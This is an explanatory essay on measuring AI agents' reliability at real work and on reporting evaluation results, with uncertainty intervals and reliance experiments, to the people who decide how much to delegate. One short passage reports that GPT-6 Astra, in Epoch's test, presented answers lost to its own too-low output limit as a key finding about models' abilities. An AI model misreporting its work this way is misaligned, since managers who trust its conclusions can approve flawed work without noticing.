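Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on work its employees do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the group's standard for its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmark results. Leading on benchmarks was therefore not enough to show that a model could do the work unsupervised.

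*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, reports that the leaders of the previous round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. An output that meets 65% of the requirements is still a failed task, because someone would have to reject or revise it. Even a much higher score can mean frequent failure. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would produce fully acceptable work only about 12% of the time. To succeed half the time, it would have to meet each requirement about 97% of the time.

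In one of the failures in the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on the tested models' output length that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusion could have missed the error and approved the work.

The October round of Epoch's test had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Scoring zero instead of 65% on two of them would lower a model's average by about 12 points, so a few results could change how the models rank. Epoch's work is also mostly research and writing, so an organisation that does other work might rank the models differently.

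The average can also understate progress, because evaluators may drop a task once a model is good enough to be trusted with it. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Does rising capability bring reliability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers cannot rely on improving accuracy alone, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They accept that a model that never made a mistake would also be perfectly consistent.

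The case for capability is stronger than that reply suggests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The dashboard also supports it when one looks at repeated success instead of the overall reliability score. If C is an agent's average outcome consistency, the chance that two runs at the same task both succeed is

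accuracy − (1 − C)/4

After correcting for having only five runs per task, that chance is about 10% for the least accurate agent and 75% for the most accurate. Once an agent has completed a task, its chance of completing it again is about 63% for the least accurate agent and 94% for the most accurate. This assumes that the accuracy and consistency figures come from the same runs. Reliability has improved a great deal on this measure, although the most accurate agent would still fail about one repeat in 17.

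Agents may also become reliable at a task long after they first manage to do it. METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons and expects the same at higher success rates. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, or about two and a half doublings. If that ratio holds, an agent that now succeeds at a task half the time will need 17 months of progress to succeed 80% of the time at the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, or 10 months at the faster pace of one every four months that Newsroom America reports. The extrapolation for GPT-5 implies that reaching 99% would take nearly three years even at the faster pace.

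Once an agent becomes reliable at one-hour tasks, users may start giving it day-long ones before it is reliable at those. It may succeed at only half of them, as it once did with one-hour tasks, so users could find it about as unreliable as before, even though it has improved.

In tests on complete jobs, AI systems have improved quickly but still fail most of the time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often human evaluators judged an AI's work on freelance projects to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The best rate rose from 2.5% when the benchmark was released to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5.

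The kind of error matters as well as the number. After using Fable 5.2, Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its remaining weaknesses were no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, which made them harder to describe. They may also be harder for a reviewer to spot. Suppose a new model makes errors in 4% of tasks instead of 10%, but its reviewer now catches 80% of them instead of 95%. The share of tasks with an undetected error would rise from 0.5% to 0.8%, even though the model made fewer errors. An evaluator can measure how many errors reviewers catch by giving them work that contains known errors and counting how many they find.

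## How should evaluation results be presented to the people who decide?

People deciding how much to delegate should see how many tasks the system attempted, how many it failed, how much harm the failures did, and how much its results could differ on new tasks. Many published evaluations give only an average score. Better reports would make better decisions possible, but there is little evidence that people would decide better with them.

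### What evaluators publish now

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tested hiring software for bias. Of the 28 sets of results in those studies, 21 gave single figures with no indication of how much they might vary. Only four gave some measure of variation for every result. Most of the studies date from before 2023 and all concern hiring, so they may not represent AI evaluation today.

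*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a broader and more recent audit, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models and grouped them by model, benchmark and scoring rule. In 96.5% of the groups, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing. The settings most often missing were the limit on output length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results. The outside evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the project's software didn't read, but a buyer would have to find them.

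Only 1.8% of the pairs had results from more than one source. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task and two organisations each run it once on the same 100 tasks, their scores will differ by more than five points about a third of the time.

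Adding a margin of error wouldn't show how much a result depends on the definition used. Wilson and colleagues reanalysed a test in which a language model ranked the CVs of equally qualified Black and white men. They counted an outcome as discriminatory if one group's selection rate was less than 80% of the other's, a traditional legal rule of thumb. By that standard, 55% of the rankings were discriminatory, with a 95% interval of 54% to 57%. When they lowered the threshold to 67%, only 21% were. The choice of threshold therefore mattered far more than sampling error, and someone who saw only the narrow interval would think the result was much more certain than it was.

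### Rewriting "92% accurate"

Suppose a vendor says that its AI agent for changing customers' orders is "92% accurate" because it handled 46 of 50 test orders correctly. If those 50 were a random sample of the orders a business handles, the 95% interval for the true success rate is about 81% to 97%. With 1,000 such orders a month, the business should expect about 30 to 190 failures a month.

A fuller report of this invented test could still fit on half a page.

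| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Successes | 46 of 50 orders |
| Likely range for similar orders | 81% to 97%, or roughly 30 to 190 failures per 1,000 |
| Where it failed | 3 of 5 orders with several delivery addresses, and 1 of 45 others |
| Severity | Three failures left the order unchanged, and one sent goods to the wrong address |
| Attempts | One per order, all counted |
| Human help | None |
| Version | The vendor's November release, with the same model and settings as the product on sale |
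| Not tested | Orders in other languages, the December rush, attempted fraud |
| Who ran the test | The vendor, on orders the customer drew at random |

Several of these items could change the decision. If the vendor had given the agent two attempts at each order and counted the better one, a 92% score would mean a success rate of about 72% per attempt, assuming the attempts were independent. If a person had rescued the agent in six of the 46 successes, its unaided score would be 40 out of 50, with an interval of 67% to 89%. The severity line shows one misdirected parcel in 50 orders, which is consistent with as many as 105 in 1,000, so the test provides little information about how often the worst failure happens.

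If a check costs $2 and a failure costs $20, then by the earlier rule the business saves money by skipping checks when the failure rate is below 10%. The observed rate of 8% is below that threshold, but the interval extends to 19%. The test would need nearly 900 orders with the same failure rate to bring the upper end down to 10%.

The breakdown by type of order is more useful. For orders with several addresses, the interval for the failure rate is 23% to 88%, so even five orders are enough to show that someone should check orders of this type. For the other orders, the interval is 0.4% to 12%, which is a fairly good case for delegating them. The tester should choose these groups before seeing the results, because if the 50 orders are divided in enough ways, one group will look bad by chance.

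The method for calculating the interval matters in small samples. The formula in most introductory textbooks would give 84% to nearly 100% here, which is too optimistic at both ends. If all 50 orders had succeeded, it would give exactly 100%, with no margin of error, even though the failure rate could be as high as 6% by the rule of three. The score interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, avoids this problem and gives the 81% to 97% above.

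*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends reporting an uncertainty interval for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives an interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better, because the two intervals overlap.

That conclusion is right for 83 and 87, but overlapping intervals aren't a reliable test when both models answer the same questions. Suppose the rival scores 90 by correctly answering every question the first model got right, plus seven more. The intervals still overlap, yet if the models were equally good, all seven disagreements would favour the same model less than 2% of the time. A buyer choosing between two systems should therefore ask for a question-by-question comparison as well as the two scores.

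### What the proposed standards ask for

An evaluator also has to say which tasks a score is meant to describe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this in February 2026. NIST's *New Report* defines benchmark accuracy as how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy as how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose the order agent would handle the same 46 of the 50 test orders correctly every time. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 92%, but its success rate on next month's orders could still be anywhere from 81% to 97%. Repeating the test on the same 50 orders would not narrow that range.

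NIST recommends considering a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI's ability. This can give narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. It can also show whether the failures behind an average are concentrated on certain questions or spread across many. The AIs NIST tested averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, they behaved more like the steady agent described earlier, with results that varied more between questions, but less across repeated attempts at the same question, than on the logic problems.

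Reuel and colleagues propose Evaluation Cards, a format that mainly addresses missing context, based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Each card combines information about the benchmark, the model and the test run. It flags missing settings and thin documentation, and shows who reported the score and whether other reports disagree. Researchers can see every setting, while other readers get a plain-language summary, such as a statement that nobody documented how the model was prompted. Evaluators don't have to fill in every field.

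Neither approach would show a company how its own staff would use the system. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose a programme called FRAME to study that. Large panels of people would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe how they used, adapted or abandoned them. FRAME would turn these accounts into indicators of how useful the system is and how much extra work it creates. Even a correct answer creates extra work if someone spends an hour verifying it. Schwartz and Waters also object to figures such as an "11% hallucination rate" that are given without stating what the 11% is a share of, who was using the system and under what conditions.

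| Proposal | What evaluators would provide | How it handles uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's statistical guidance | The population of tasks the score describes, and the assumptions behind the estimate | Separate intervals for the test questions and for similar ones |
| Evaluation Cards | Test design, settings, source of the score and known limitations | Flags scores that disagree, but ignores sampling error |
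| FRAME | Trials with many users doing realistic tasks | Treats differences between users as a finding |
| ISED's guide | Purpose, method, model settings, limitations and conflicts of interest | Intervals for almost every result |

These proposals are complementary and voluntary. The worked report above uses parts of all of them except FRAME, which would require a trial with the company's staff or people like them.

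Much of the official guidance is written for evaluators rather than for the people who use their results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a separate draft in January 2026, names technical staff as the main audience. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) responded to that draft by asking NIST to acknowledge non-technical readers, since evaluations increasingly inform insurance and certification. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope. It does ask evaluators to compare automated marking with human judgement on a representative sample, which would help a buyer know whether the 46 successes were real.

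### Does the wording change what people do?

Telling people a machine's accuracy can make them rely on it more, even when the figure shows that the machine is useless. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the reviews were fake. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

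Participants working alone were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Those who saw a machine's prediction beside each review were right 62% of the time, and those who also read a true statement that the machine was about 87% accurate were right 75% of the time.

Lai and Tan then told other groups that the same machine was only 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Participants followed it less as the stated figure fell, but the decline was small. Even those who read "50%" followed it significantly more than those who saw no figure at all. On a task with two equally likely answers, a machine that is right half the time is no better than a coin. (Lai and Tan call the share of predictions that people followed "trust", but in the terms used here it is reliance.)

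Adding a short explanation of the percentage nearly removed the effect. Participants who read that the machine was about 50% accurate, "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times", followed it about 10% less than those who read only the percentage. Their reliance did not differ significantly from that of people who saw no figure.

Even that level of reliance was probably too high for a machine described as a coin toss. If people who saw no figure followed the machine's right and wrong predictions equally often, they must have followed about two-thirds of them to reach 62% accuracy. Someone who ignored the machine would agree with it only about half the time.

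The frequency wording also made people's answers less accurate, because the 50% figure was false and people should have relied on the machine more. A clearer format makes people respond more to the number they read, which helps only if the number is right. Lai and Tan tried the wording only with 50% and 60%, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to "46 out of 50" for a good system. Reporting the count is still sensible, since it takes no extra effort and also shows how large the test was.

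One possible reason any figure increases reliance is that it makes the machine look properly tested. Irrelevant detail had a similar effect. When Lai and Tan highlighted random words in the reviews, as if to explain the machine's predictions, participants followed those predictions 73% of the time, significantly more than without highlighting. Highlighting the words that had influenced the machine raised this to 79%. An evaluation report full of technical detail could likewise make a system seem more reliable than the results justify.

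### Showing people a random sample

A random sample of outcomes could be as vivid as a demonstration and as trustworthy as a track record. The vendor would provide a numbered list of all 50 orders, and the customer would draw ten at random and see exactly what the agent did with each. To hide a failure, the vendor would have to remove it from the list beforehand, which the customer could detect by comparing the list with its own records.

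The earlier speed-dating experiments give some reason to think such a sample would persuade people, since a model's results on people's own tasks affected their choices several times as much as a stated accuracy did. But those workers saw a summary percentage, so the experiments don't show how people would react to reading individual cases.

Ten cases can easily mislead. If four of 50 orders failed, about 40% of customers who draw ten will see no failures, and they might trust the agent more than if they had only read the count. Showing all four failures as well would prevent this but could make customers trust the agent too little, because the B-12 experiments found that one failure story lowered people's opinion of a treatment even beside an icon array that already counted that failure.

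A reasonable compromise is to show the random ten and the four failures separately, with the full count above both. The customer would see what ordinary work looks like and what goes wrong, and would know that the failures are not typical. If a longer record contained hundreds of failures, the customer could draw a random sample of those too. Every Eval Ever, the public repository that supplies test results to Evaluation Cards, can store individual answers as well as totals, so some of the infrastructure for this already exists.

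### Judging a format by the decisions it produces

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure whether a report helped people decide. Asking them whether they understood the report, or how much they trust the system, doesn't show this. In the paper's set-up, a person makes their own judgement, then sees the AI's and chooses between them. The person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they side with the AI.

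People can lose out by siding with the AI too often or too rarely, or by siding with it in the wrong cases. To separate these errors, Guo and colleagues compare four scores:

- **B** is what the person actually scored.
- **R₀** is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the person.
- **R** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best choice in each case given the available information.
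- **Rᵐ** is the best possible score for someone who sides with the AI exactly as often as the person did.

They then define

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Dividing by R − R₀ expresses each loss as a share of what good case-by-case judgement could add.

The same idea can be adapted to delegation. Suppose the business has 900 simple orders a month, of which the agent gets 2% wrong, and 100 orders with several addresses, of which it gets 62% wrong. The overall error rate is 8%. Checking an order costs $2 and catches any error, and an uncaught error costs $20.

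| Orders the manager has checked | Checks | Failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| None | $0 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| The 100 with several addresses | $200 | $360 | $560 |
| 100 chosen at random | $200 | $1,440 | $1,640 |
| The 100 with several addresses and 400 others | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 |

A manager who knows only that the agent is "92% accurate" can do no better on average than to check nothing, which costs $1,600 a month. A manager who also knows where the agent fails can reduce that to $560, so a breakdown of its failures is worth up to $1,040 a month.

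The manager who checks 100 random orders delegates the right number of orders but chooses the wrong ones, so the whole $1,080 above the minimum is discrimination loss. That is slightly more than the breakdown could have saved. The manager who checks 400 extra orders identifies the risky ones correctly but delegates too few orders, so the extra $640 is reliance loss. Telling both managers to trust the agent more would help only the second.

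To compare formats, a researcher could randomly assign managers to see the headline figure, the half-page report or the random sample, then calculate what their decisions would cost. A format that raised trust but left those costs unchanged would have failed.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original study had suggested that explanations led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. A warning to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good, while information about which questions it tended to get wrong could have helped.

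They also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment and found that people would have done better in every version by always following the machine. The machine was 87% accurate and unaided people were 51% accurate, so human judgement could add almost nothing. The accuracy statement and the genuine highlighting led to similar reliance losses, but discrimination losses were smaller with the accuracy statement. This is surprising, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which predictions are wrong. Perhaps the statement made people read more carefully.

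The discrimination loss depends on how well the ideal decision-maker could have done, which is hard to estimate when every case is unique. Guo and colleagues' main calculation effectively lets the ideal decision-maker learn from the answers in the data, which makes R too high. Their conclusions held under a more conservative estimate, but readers should be less confident in the exact percentages than in the overall pattern.

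### Too much detail and selective detail

Schwartz and Waters cite research on communication between experts and lay people suggesting that more technical detail can leave decision-makers less sure what to do. They think leaders need the gist of the value and the risk. Policy staff told Reuel and colleagues that they had little time to piece technical results together. This is a good reason to put the count, the worst failure and the untested conditions first, and leave settings such as temperature to an appendix.

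A summary can also leave out too much. Wilson and colleagues propose an AI Risk Report Card that ends in a single rating, which is "very high risk" for their CV example. That rating combines moderate harm with high uncertainty about what counts as discrimination. Someone who read only the rating would not know whether the system needed fixing or the definition of discrimination needed settling. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the card is useful, and Reuel and colleagues have yet to do the systematic usability study they plan for their own.

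The harder objection is that evaluators can choose what to disclose, and they have legitimate reasons to withhold some things. ISED's guide advises against publishing successful methods of bypassing a model's safeguards or test questions about making weapons. It also recommends keeping much of any test set private, because developers may otherwise train new models on it. Evaluators can still describe how they built the test and share sensitive details with governments or other trusted bodies. These reasons would not justify hiding the number of failures on a customer's orders.

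A report can be accurate in every line and still mislead if the vendor left out other tests it ran. Suppose the order agent's true success rate is 85% and the vendor tests it ten times, on 50 new orders each time. The agent has about a 70% chance of scoring at least 46 out of 50 in at least one of those tests. If its best score is 46, the vendor could publish only that test, with a correctly calculated interval of 81% to 97%, and readers of the half-page report would not know about the other nine.

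As with a demonstration, the remedy is to register the plan before the first attempt and publish every result. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but Reuel and colleagues found it empty for all 635 benchmarks in their collection.
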